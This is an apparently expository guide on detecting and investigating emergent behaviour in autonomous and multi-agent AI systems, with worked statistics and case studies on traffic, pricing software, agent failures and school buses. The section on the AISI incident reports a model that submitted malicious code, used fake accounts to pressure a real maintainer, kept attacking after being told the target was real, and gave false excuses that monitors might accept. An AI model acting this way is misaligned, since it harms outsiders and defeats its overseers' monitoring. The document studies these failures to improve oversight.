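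Vehicles that don't affect each other can still stop at the same time because of a shared cause, such as traffic. Suppose each is stopped 1% of the time in the quiet half of the day and 3% in the busy half. The average number stopped is still 16, but the standard deviation over the whole day is about 9, so an operator who ignored the time of day would mistake traffic for interaction. Comparing only readings from the same hour on similar days removes this effect. Weather and road closures can still stop many vehicles at once, so a high ratio is a reason to investigate further, perhaps by deliberately disturbing a few vehicles.

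**Clusters in one place.** The operator may also want to know whether too many vehicles have stopped in one district. If 20 districts have 40 vehicles each, the average district has 0.8 stopped vehicles. If the vehicles are independent, the chance of six or more in a particular district is about 1 in 7,300. With 20 districts and a reading every ten minutes, some district would reach six about once every two and a half days. Setting the alarm at eight vehicles reduces this to about once a year. The threshold therefore has to account for how many places and times the monitor checks.

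### Measuring what only the group can reveal

Variance tests miss some kinds of interaction. Suppose two delivery robots keep meeting in a corridor. Each picks a side at random, and they block each other if they pick the same side. Knowing one robot's choice doesn't help predict a blockage, since the chance is 50% either way, but knowing both choices tells you whether one will happen. Information that is available only from several parts together is called synergistic.

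Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose making this the test of emergence. In their view, a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. For two parts, they divide the information about the outcome into four amounts:

- **Redundant:** either part provides it.
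- **Unique to the first part.**
- **Unique to the second part.**
- **Synergistic:** only the two together provide it.

Information is measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose the first agent's actions give 0.3 bits about whether a task will succeed, the second agent's give 0.2, and the two together give 0.7. These three measurements aren't enough to determine four amounts, so the analyst needs another rule. A common one sets the redundant information equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts:

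1. The redundant information is 0.2 bits.
2. The first agent's unique information is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 bits.
3. The second agent's unique information is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.
4. The synergistic information is what remains, 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.4 bits.

The synergy depends on the rule used to calculate the redundant information. If another rule gave 0.1 bits of redundant information, the synergy would be 0.3 bits. The rule used here gives the largest possible redundancy and therefore the largest possible synergy.

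The calculation also needs a lot of data. Suppose an analyst records only whether each of two agents is above or below its usual level, and uses this to predict both agents' next states. With 20 rounds of data, the current states would appear to provide about 0.3 bits of information about the next states even if both agents acted entirely at random. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation on shuffled records, in which any real link is broken, and subtract the typical result from the original one.

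With more than two parts, the number of amounts grows so fast that the full calculation is impractical for six or more. Researchers usually examine pairs or groups of three instead, or use a simpler score for the whole group:

score = information the group's total gives about its own next value − the sum of what each part gives about that value

A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative one does not rule it out. If ten agents each provide the same 0.1 bits and the total provides 0.5, the score is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, because the formula subtracts the shared information ten times.

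Defining emergence as synergy also leaves out behaviour that operators care about. If every vehicle in a fleet brakes at the same instant, an operator can tell from any one of them what the others are doing. Riedl and Rosas state that perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. The variance test would flag this behaviour immediately, so it makes sense to use it alongside a synergy measure.

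### Ten language models and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies these measures to groups of AI agents playing a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see each other's guesses and don't know how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

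Agents that all think alike do badly in this game. Suppose the target is 183. If all ten guess 18, the total is 180, which is too low, so they all move up to 19. The total is then 190, which is too high, so they all go back to 18. Each agent is responding sensibly, but the group's error alternates between −3 and +7 forever. To win, the agents need to behave differently from one another, for example with seven guessing 18 and three guessing 19.

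Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the game's instructions. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a job and personality. In the third, agents received all of this and were also asked to think about what the others might guess.

The main controls were two kinds of shuffled record. One swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which removes any lasting roles. The other shifted agents' records in time, which preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others.

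On the whole-group score, about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the test couldn't identify particular groups as emergent. When Riedl combined the results of all the groups, the evidence for synergy was very strong. Weak synergy in many groups could explain this, but so could a small systematic error in the shuffled controls that added up over 600 groups. Synergy between pairs of agents was easier to detect and was significant in about 32% of groups.

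Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that halved the remaining range each time, without regard to the others. In a version of this test with finer data, only the groups told to think about the others showed more synergy than such agents would produce. This finding depends on the choice of control, because the same groups failed a simpler one that removed steady trends over time. Riedl attributes that failure to sparse data.

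Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so more coordination did not clearly lead to more wins. Groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high. Riedl interprets this combination as agents sharing a goal while playing different roles.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents, which used the smallest model, mostly kept oscillating. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in endless loops as they tried to reconcile their own search with the group's confusing feedback.

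Riedl cautions that the study used a single task and could miss synergy among larger sets of agents. The results suggest that synergy measures are more useful to an operator for comparing hundreds of runs, such as those before and after a change of instructions, than for explaining one incident.

A simpler check for beneficial synergy is to look at tasks that no part can do alone. Riedl and Rosas apply it to an earlier study of people answering questions with an AI's help. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy if the AI merely helps people recall something they already knew. An operator can rule out the effect of extra thinking time by giving a comparison group the same extra time without the AI.

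### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The strongest field evidence of coordination between automated systems comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had detailed records of what each station charged because stations there have to report their prices.

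They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred this from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the researchers, describe four markers:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

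For each marker, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as using the software if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, which was true of about 20% of stations. Some stations must have met this test by chance, because every marker has a week of greatest change even if nothing important happened. But most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available, so the method probably identified many real users.

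Stations that chose the software might have differed from the others in ways that also affected their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that its headquarters supported adoption. They then estimated the effect of only the adoption explained by this support. The estimate is reliable only if headquarters changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time.

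Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. The size of the effect is less certain than this pattern, because an earlier working paper by Assad put the average increase at 9% and the increase in two-station markets where both adopted at 28%.

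That pattern fits the practical definition of emergence well. The software did not raise margins at stations with no competitors, which show what it does alone. Margins rose only when several automated stations competed with each other.

The price records also suggest how this happened. After every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A price cut that competitors match at once wins few customers, so stations have little reason to make one. Each response would look like ordinary competition in a single station's log.

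Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved. They also could not tell whether competing stations used the same software, which might have helped the stations coordinate. They suggest that regulators test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them. For example, a tester could cut a simulated competitor's price and see how the program responds.

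### Looking without a preset measure

All these methods require someone to choose what to measure. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, explain why that is difficult for autonomous systems. Developers cannot predict every condition, and they may lack the language to specify even the behaviour they observe. People can also behave differently around a machine. If drivers take more liberties with autonomous vehicles than with each other, the result is a new kind of traffic that testing the vehicle alone would not reveal.

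An operator can search for unspecified interactions by training a program to tell real records from scrambled ones. Suppose the operator has 500 hours of fleet records. For each hour, the operator creates a scrambled version by combining vehicle records from the same weekday and time, with each vehicle's record taken from a different week. This preserves each vehicle's normal behaviour but breaks any links between vehicles.

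The operator trains the program on 400 real and 400 scrambled hours, then tests it on the remaining 200. If the vehicles are independent, the program should be right about half the time. If it classifies 124 of the 200 hours correctly, or 62%, the result is 3.4 standard errors above chance. The operator can then examine which features the program relied on. Some may reflect shared causes, such as rain, but others may reflect interactions that nobody had thought to measure.

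People can also find possible interactions by watching other systems. Marron and Harel (2026), in *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems*, propose that engineers and AI models criticise videos of machines other than the one they are building. The method has four main steps:

1. Choose videos of different systems working in related surroundings.
2. Have several people and AI models examine each video separately. They look for interactions, unstated assumptions, missing elements and actions whose success the machine doesn't check.
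3. Compare their comments, paying particular attention to points that only one examiner raised.
4. Apply the useful points to the design, testing and deployment of the engineers' own system.

In early trials, AI models typically produced 10 to 20 points per video, including some that people had missed at first. People also found points that the models had missed. For drones delivering parcels, the models generated questions about how the drone would detect that the ground was dry, and how anyone could confirm a delivery if the parcel might blow away. For a robot that kills weeds with a laser, a model generated a question about how the robot checked its work, since heat damage to plants takes time to show.

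The models usually examined frames at fixed intervals, such as one per second, so they missed some brief events. The models detected these events when Marron and Harel told them to examine chosen moments more closely.

Marron and Harel judged all the points relevant and none plainly wrong. This is encouraging, but they did not report an independent assessment or how many important problems both the people and the models had missed. The models raised more points when given special instructions for a second look at the same video. A second look without those instructions might also have produced new points, so this doesn't show that the instructions helped.

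They don't claim the videos are enough to validate or debug the machines shown. They haven't yet measured whether the method improves real projects or is worth its cost, and they plan to study whether it also works on videos of the engineers' own system.

A comment on a video is useful to an operator mainly as a suggestion about what to measure. For example, one question in Marron and Harel's guidelines is whether people form lanes in a corridor when robotic carts are present. A hospital could investigate this by recording how far from the wall people walk with and without a cart nearby, at similar times of day, and checking whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

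## Tracing an anomaly to its cause and checking the repair

Alarms, shuffled records and comments on videos can show an operator that something is wrong, but not why. Investigators usually preserve the record first, then rebuild the timeline, list the possible causes, replay the event with one thing changed, and test the repair on cases that played no part in its design.

### An investigation from start to finish

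Suppose a warehouse uses three AI agents. A forecaster estimates how much stock the warehouse needs, a buyer places the orders, and a checker approves them. One week the warehouse needs 400 boxes of gloves, but 4,800 arrive.

The operator first preserves the evidence. Recorders overwrite old data, engineers clear an agent's memory when they restart it, and a supplier may replace a rented model at any time. So the operator copies the trace, the agents' instructions and memory, the catalogue page, and the name of the model version that answered to a place the agents can't edit. The operator has to do this before anyone assesses how serious the event is, because some of the evidence may be lost during the assessment.

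The operator then combines the copies into a timeline:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 02:10 | Model name in each answer | A new model version starts answering |
| Sunday, 18:00 | Catalogue | The entry for gloves changes from "box" to "case of 12" |
| Monday, 09:00:04 | Trace | The forecaster writes "gloves: 400" |
| Monday, 09:00:31 | Trace | The buyer orders 400 from the search results without opening the product page |
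| Monday, 09:00:40 | Trace | The checker compares 400 with 400 and approves |
| Wednesday | Delivery record | 4,800 boxes arrive |

Monday's trace contains neither of the weekend's events, so an investigator who started from the first visible mistake would have missed both.

The buyer, the new model, the changed catalogue, the forecaster's missing unit and the checker's comparison of only numbers could each explain the mistake. Someone reading the trace would probably blame the buyer, which placed the order. Listing all five makes it harder to stop at the first plausible one.

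To choose between them, the operator restores Monday's inputs, disconnects the team from the real ordering page and runs the task 50 times for each change.

| What the operator changed | Wrong orders in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Friday's model version | 28 |
| Friday's catalogue entry | 0 |
| The forecaster writes "400 boxes" | 3 |
| The checker must compare units | 2 |

The unchanged runs are needed because a replay is useful only if it can reproduce the failure. If none of the 50 had gone wrong, the copy would have been missing something. They also show that the team gets the order right 40% of the time without any change, so one successful run after a change would have been little evidence that the change worked.

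The new model seems to make little difference, but 50 runs are too few to rule out a larger effect. Its estimated effect is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to +23. Each of the other three changes prevents nearly all the failures, so it would be misleading to name one of them as the cause. The operator can't stop suppliers from editing their catalogues, so the practical repair is to make the forecaster include units in its output and the checker compare them.

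The operator then tries the repair on other orders, such as ink sold by the litre and boots sold by the pair. A bad repair, such as just telling the buyer that gloves come in cases of 12, would also pass a test on gloves alone. The operator should also count how many correct orders the stricter checker now rejects.

### Which agent, and at which step

A person can read the whole trace of the glove order, but a trace from a team of agents may contain hundreds of steps. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could read such traces instead. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

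The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Models identified the agent more accurately when given the whole log at once, and the step more accurately when they went through the log one step at a time. In a log with four agents and 50 steps, guessing would name the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. The models therefore did better than chance, but an engineer who trusted the named step would usually have looked in the wrong place. Current models are much more capable than those of early 2025, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

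By this definition, the forecaster is responsible for the glove order because its missing unit came first. But changing the checker worked about as well as changing the forecaster, so the forecaster isn't necessarily the best place for a repair.

In their November 2026 survey of agent logs, Wang, Sun and colleagues describe several newer approaches, including tools that narrow the search before making a judgement. RAFFLES, for example, repeatedly proposes, evaluates and refines explanations. Narrowing makes long logs manageable, but a tool that discards the decisive part of a log can't recover it later.

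Other tools, such as AgenTracer and Aegis, learn from failures whose source is known because researchers produced them by replay or fault injection. But artificial faults may not resemble natural ones, which was a problem for some root-cause methods tested on cloud software.

FAMAS runs the same task many times and looks for agents and actions that appear mainly in failed runs. One common formula for this kind of suspicion score, called Ochiai, is:

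score = failed runs with the action / √(all failed runs × all runs with the action)

Suppose that in the 50 unchanged glove runs, the buyer skipped the product page in 27 of the 30 failures and 3 of the 20 successes. This shortcut scores 27 / √(30 × 30) = 0.90. The forecaster left out the unit in all 50 runs, so that omission scores 30 / √(30 × 50) ≈ 0.77. The buyer's shortcut ranks higher, yet adding the unit would have prevented nearly all the failures. Like causal discovery, this kind of score works poorly when the cause never varies.

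DoVer tests a suspected cause by changing the message, instruction or plan in question and rerunning the rest of the task. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that this examines the suspected step's effect directly, whereas statistics and past cases only make a suspicion plausible.

Reruns can still mislead if there are too few. Suppose an investigator of the glove order tries one rerun for each of five suspected causes, none of which affects the outcome. If each rerun has a 40% chance of succeeding by luck, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one suspect will look like the cause. Another tool, SymTrace, reduces this problem by saving snapshots and holding everything before the changed step fixed, though later steps can still vary.

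Some failures can't be assigned to a single agent. If two agents keep undoing each other's edits, correcting either one would end the loop, and each may be following its instructions. Wang, Sun and colleagues also conclude that a single agent or step is too small a unit for some problems.

### Replay after a security incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AISI had been testing how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks, and some of the models had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

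AISI then looked beyond the run that had raised the alarm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models were off.

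Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken them for part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replay.

When the record of an agent's task grows too long for the model to read at once, the software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added to it as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

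They let the model resume its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing its tools' responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model each edited summary and asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

The edits changed the model's answers, and with about four of them, most answers were that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the model still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

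If Mythos 5 had merely lacked information, the edits should have stopped it, so an honest mistake is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The explicit prohibition worked far better than the facts, though with only 25 samples, the true rate of ignoring it could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a prohibition would usually appear in the user's or operator's instructions, where it might carry more weight.

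The researchers also examined the reasons the model gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons they found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours completing tasks contributed to it. Their evidence for the role of training is indirect because they had no access to the training details.

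This is a problem for monitors that read an agent's reasoning, since a false excuse can make a harmful action look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's own monitors would probably not have flagged a similar incident at the company. Anthropic explains that in some earlier incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In those incidents, the company also found that Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards treating its targets as simulated. The agreement between the two investigations is useful, although the groups discussed their findings with each other. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also due to review the AISI case.

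The starting point of a replay can affect its result. AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had prepared its attack. According to XenoSpectrum, recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but models that had begun an attack almost never stopped. The same 16 facts might have had more effect if the replays had started earlier. The researchers also left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of these replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

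### Repairing the environment and the model

AISI could repair its test environment without knowing exactly why the model had behaved as it did. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed the design of the tests. The original design was part of the problem. XenoSpectrum reports that some challenges had configuration errors that put the network needed for the intended solution off limits.

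It is harder to tell whether anyone has repaired the model. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, never did.

But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. New test cases are good evidence that a repair worked only if the component can't tell them apart from real work.

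GPT-5.5 also never tried to deliver the code, but its written reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. It might therefore try if somebody removed those obstacles.

### The Austin school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In Austin, cameras on the buses record vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out. From the start of the 2025/26 school year, the school district reported that Waymo's driverless cars were among these vehicles.

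The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025. Waymo updated its software on 17 November. A week later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Topka cited a letter in which the district listed 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Topka asked whether Waymo had done so, whether it had a suitable software fix, and whether it would file a recall. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

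The violations continued in January. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January at about 7:55 am. A bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

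The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The district reported another violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 12 January, the car had already stopped and asked the worker about the right thing. Software that was better at noticing buses would not have changed the worker's answer. It might have made such errors more common, if a more cautious car asks for help more often. A software repair can leave the human part of the system unchanged, so an investigator has to test that part too.

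The NTSB's account does not explain the worker's answer. The picture might have been unclear, a passing vehicle might have blocked the view, or the worker might have misunderstood "active signals" or made a careless mistake. An operator could investigate by mixing the recorded scene into the ordinary requests of 50 other workers, with no car acting on their answers. If 20 of them also answered "No", the picture or the question would be the likely problem, and retraining one person would not help. If only one did, a careless mistake would be more likely.

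The operator should replay the car's side as well. Waymo's cars can reject remote advice, so replaying the scene with the answer "Yes", and again with no answer, would show whether the car drove on because of the "No" or would have done so anyway. If the "No" was the cause, one possible repair is to make the car stay put while its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the worker says. The car would then wait unnecessarily when its cameras detect a stop arm that isn't there.

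Waymo has said that none of the events in Austin involved a collision and that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. The 12 January scene shows that human drivers break this law too, but one bus stop can't establish which group does so more often. Comparing them would require the number of violations per encounter for both groups, counted by the same cameras.

As of 3 March 2026, the NTSB was still determining the probable cause of the 12 January incident and similar ones, and it intended to issue safety recommendations. It mentioned NHTSA's preliminary evaluation but reported no findings from it.

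### How many clean encounters are enough

After a repair, an operator wants to know how long a run of good behaviour has to be before it means something. Suppose a car fails in a share *p* of its encounters with stopped school buses, and the encounters are independent. The chance of *n* encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

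This is the rule of three, which also bounds how common a link can be when it never appears in recorded traffic. The 95% confidence comes from the 5% in the equation.

| Clean encounters | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A low failure rate after a repair does not necessarily mean the repair worked. If the car failed once in 500 encounters before the repair, it would have a 55% chance of getting through 300 without a failure even if the repair did nothing. The operator needs about 1,500 encounters without a failure before that chance falls to 5%.

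If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two failures it becomes 6.3. One failure in 3,000 encounters therefore supports only "under 1 in 630". A small correction justifies resetting the failure count to zero only if it really changed the system, and in that case the earlier clean encounters no longer count either.

Operators also tend to make repairs just after a bad spell. If a fleet averages two violations a month and the operator acts after a month with six, the next month will probably be better even if the repair does nothing, and there is a 14% chance that it will have no violations.

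The count is valid only if somebody would have noticed any failure. If the bus cameras catch only 80% of violations, 3,000 encounters without a recorded violation support a limit of 3 / (0.8 × 3,000), or 1 in 800. Weeks in the school holidays don't add to the count, because the buses aren't running.

The encounters must also be independent. Suppose 300 of them took place at just ten bus stops, and the car either always copes or always fails at any given stop. The operator then has only ten independent results, which is much weaker evidence than one encounter at each of 300 stops would provide. Those ten results are consistent with failures at up to 26% of stops.

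### What changed traffic and new updates do to the count

Like a dependency map, a clean record applies only to conditions similar to those in which it was collected. Suppose 3,000 clean encounters included 2,970 in daylight and 30 in the dark. Together they support a failure rate under 1 in 1,000, but the 30 dark ones alone support only a rate under 9.5%. If in winter 40% of encounters are in the dark, and the car fails in 9.5% of those, the overall failure rate becomes 3.8%. That is 38 times the limit the record seemed to establish, although the car has not changed. The operator should therefore keep separate counts for the conditions that might matter.

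The human path needs its own count too. If the car asks a remote worker for help in 5% of encounters, 3,000 clean encounters contain only 150 answers, which support a wrong-answer rate below 2%. If an update then makes the car ask in 20% of encounters, and it always follows the answer, a 2% wrong-answer rate would by itself cause four violations in every 1,000 encounters. The old record did not rule this out, because the cars rarely asked for help when the operator collected it.

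Every update also restarts the count of clean encounters. If a fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a month and gets new software every month, no version will collect enough clean encounters to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Replaying the recorded encounters through the new version can recover some of the evidence. If the new version makes the same choices, the old record is still some evidence about similar scenes. But the replay leaves out the remote workers, so the operator has to check their answers separately.

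## Judging whether a monitoring programme is good enough

To correct the school-bus count for missed violations, an operator would need to know what share of violations the cameras catch. Without that figure, nobody can tell how strongly a low monthly count suggests that few violations occurred. An assessor should try to find it, but can begin with simpler questions.

| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
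|---|---|---|
| Which assumptions does the programme watch? | Each assumption in the safety case, with the quantity that would reveal its failure, and a reason for any left out | A tour of the dashboards |
| How often does someone test the monitors? | After every software or model update, with a record of what the monitors missed | "They raise alarms every day, so they work" |
| Who reads the alarms? | Named people with enough hours for the workload, including false alarms, and the authority to stop the service | A shared mailbox |
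| What can outsiders see? | Counts with definitions, test results, and a list of what the operator withholds | A statement that performance is good |
| What happens after a finding? | A dated trail from the alarm to the repair, evidence that the repair worked, and a search for similar cases | A closed ticket marked "fixed" |

Any operator can prepare good answers, so the assessor should check some of them against the records. The assessor could pick an assumption and ask for last week's readings. In the imaginary car, these could show how old the position reports were when the planner started work. If every reading is exactly 200 milliseconds, the recorder is probably logging the limit instead of a measurement.

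The assessor can also pick alarms at random and trace how each was handled until it was closed. Suppose the programme raised 600 alarms in three months, and 3 of a random 20 have no record of why someone closed them. Then probably between 5% and 36% of all 600, or roughly 30 to 215 alarms, lack that record. This estimate would not be valid if the operator had picked the 20.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to monitor another. Old test results are a particular problem in this arrangement, because the monitor needs a new test if a newer agent writes down less of its reasoning.

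### Planting known faults

An assessor can measure how much a programme misses by planting faults and counting how many it catches. Suppose the assessor plants 50 faults in a refund agent's work through test accounts, such as payments without a policy check, and the programme catches 41. The detection rate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 90%.

If the programme found 30 real incidents in the same period, the estimated total is 30 / 0.82, or about 37, so it missed about seven. Using the two ends of the interval gives a range of 3 to 13.

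The detection rate depends on what counts as caught. If the monitor flags 41 of 50 faults but the people reading the alarms dismiss 8 of those, only 33 lead to any action. The programme's detection rate is then 66%, even though the monitor's is 82%.

The estimate is wrong if real faults are harder to notice than the planted ones. Suppose the monitor caught 39 of 40 obvious planted faults but only 2 of 10 subtle ones. If half of all real faults are subtle, it would catch about 59% of real faults. People who build a monitor are likely to plant the faults they had in mind when they built it, so someone else should choose the faults to plant, perhaps from incidents at other companies.

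A test can't show how well the whole monitoring programme works if it bypasses part of it. Editing a stored log tests the monitor but not the recorder, whereas covering a camera lens tests both. The people reading the alarms should not know when a test is running, because they may otherwise pay closer attention than usual.

Fifty faults are too few to show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of a certain kind of fault. That would take at least 59 faults, and the monitor would have to catch all of them.

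### Comparing independent sources

Planted faults can't show how many incidents of an unforeseen kind the programme misses. To estimate that number, the assessor can compare the operator's list of incidents with one that outsiders, such as a city or a group of customers, compiled separately. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

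Suppose the operator finds 30 incidents, outsiders find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The operator found 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, then:

total = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two lists together contain 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different incidents, so an estimated total of 50 leaves about 12 on neither list. The estimate is imprecise because these numbers are small. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 42 to 69, which would leave between 4 and 31 incidents on neither list.

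The formula assumes that an incident on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is often false, because some incidents are easier for everyone to notice. The invented counts below also produce lists of 30 and 20 with 12 in common.

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 105 | 125 |
| Found by the operator | 16 | 14 | 30 |
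| Found by outsiders | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Found by both | 11 | 1 | 12 |

The true total here is 125 instead of 50, and 87 incidents are on neither list. The estimate is also too low if one source copies from the other, for instance when the operator adds incidents after reading about them in the news.

Other problems make the estimate too high. If the operator mostly watches depots and outsiders mostly watch streets, the lists will share few incidents even if each is nearly complete for its own area. Poor matching also raises the estimate, which goes from 50 to 67 if the assessor fails to recognise three of the 12 shared incidents because the recorded times differ.

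Both lists must also cover the same period and count the same thing. Waymo's 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout can't be combined in the formula with the city's 42 incidents, because the commission's measure counts long stops, while the city counted reports of trouble.

### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

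Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four known incidents can serve as planted faults for testing the second search. Finding all four would show, with 95% confidence, only that the search detects more than 47% of such incidents. Even that figure may be too high, because the people who designed the search already knew about all four. But the second search was wider, and it did address the original failure, in which some relevant transcripts never reached the reviewer.

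An assessor can look for unmonitored runs by comparing the number of records the monitor processed with a count from another source. If a company was billed for 1,040,000 agent runs in a month and its monitor processed 990,000, then 50,000 runs went unmonitored.

### What developers reported doing

Knowing what other operators do would help, but there is little evidence. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 129 people anonymously and reports 34 answers on how developers monitored autonomous components in operation. Of these, 29% concerned checking that values stayed within a range, 21% checking requirements, and 16% cross-checking results.

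With so few answers, the 95% interval for the 29% is about 17% to 46%. The researchers collected the answers between April and June 2019, earlier than the publication date suggests. The answers predate today's AI agents and, as Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues note, guidelines written specifically for autonomous systems. The researchers are now repeating the survey.

The figures therefore can't serve as a benchmark. A programme that checks only whether each component's output is within range may have been ordinary in 2019, but it would miss the fault in the imaginary car, where every component stays within its own limits.

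### What standards and laws require

| Document | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| York's SACE guidance | Voluntary, first issued in July 2022 | Evidence before deployment that the system can recognise the edge of its permitted conditions and stay safe beyond it |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard for road vehicles, published in 2022 | A process for monitoring vehicles in the field and dealing with newly discovered risks |
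| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard for autonomous products, third edition 2023 | Safety performance indicators that test the claims in the safety case |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Law, adopted in 2024 | A plan for collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system throughout its lifetime |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding in countries that apply it, in force since 2021 | Monitoring of automated lane-keeping systems in service, with reports of critical incidents to the approval authority |

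None of these sets a minimum detection rate for monitors, so an operator could comply with all of them and still miss most incidents.

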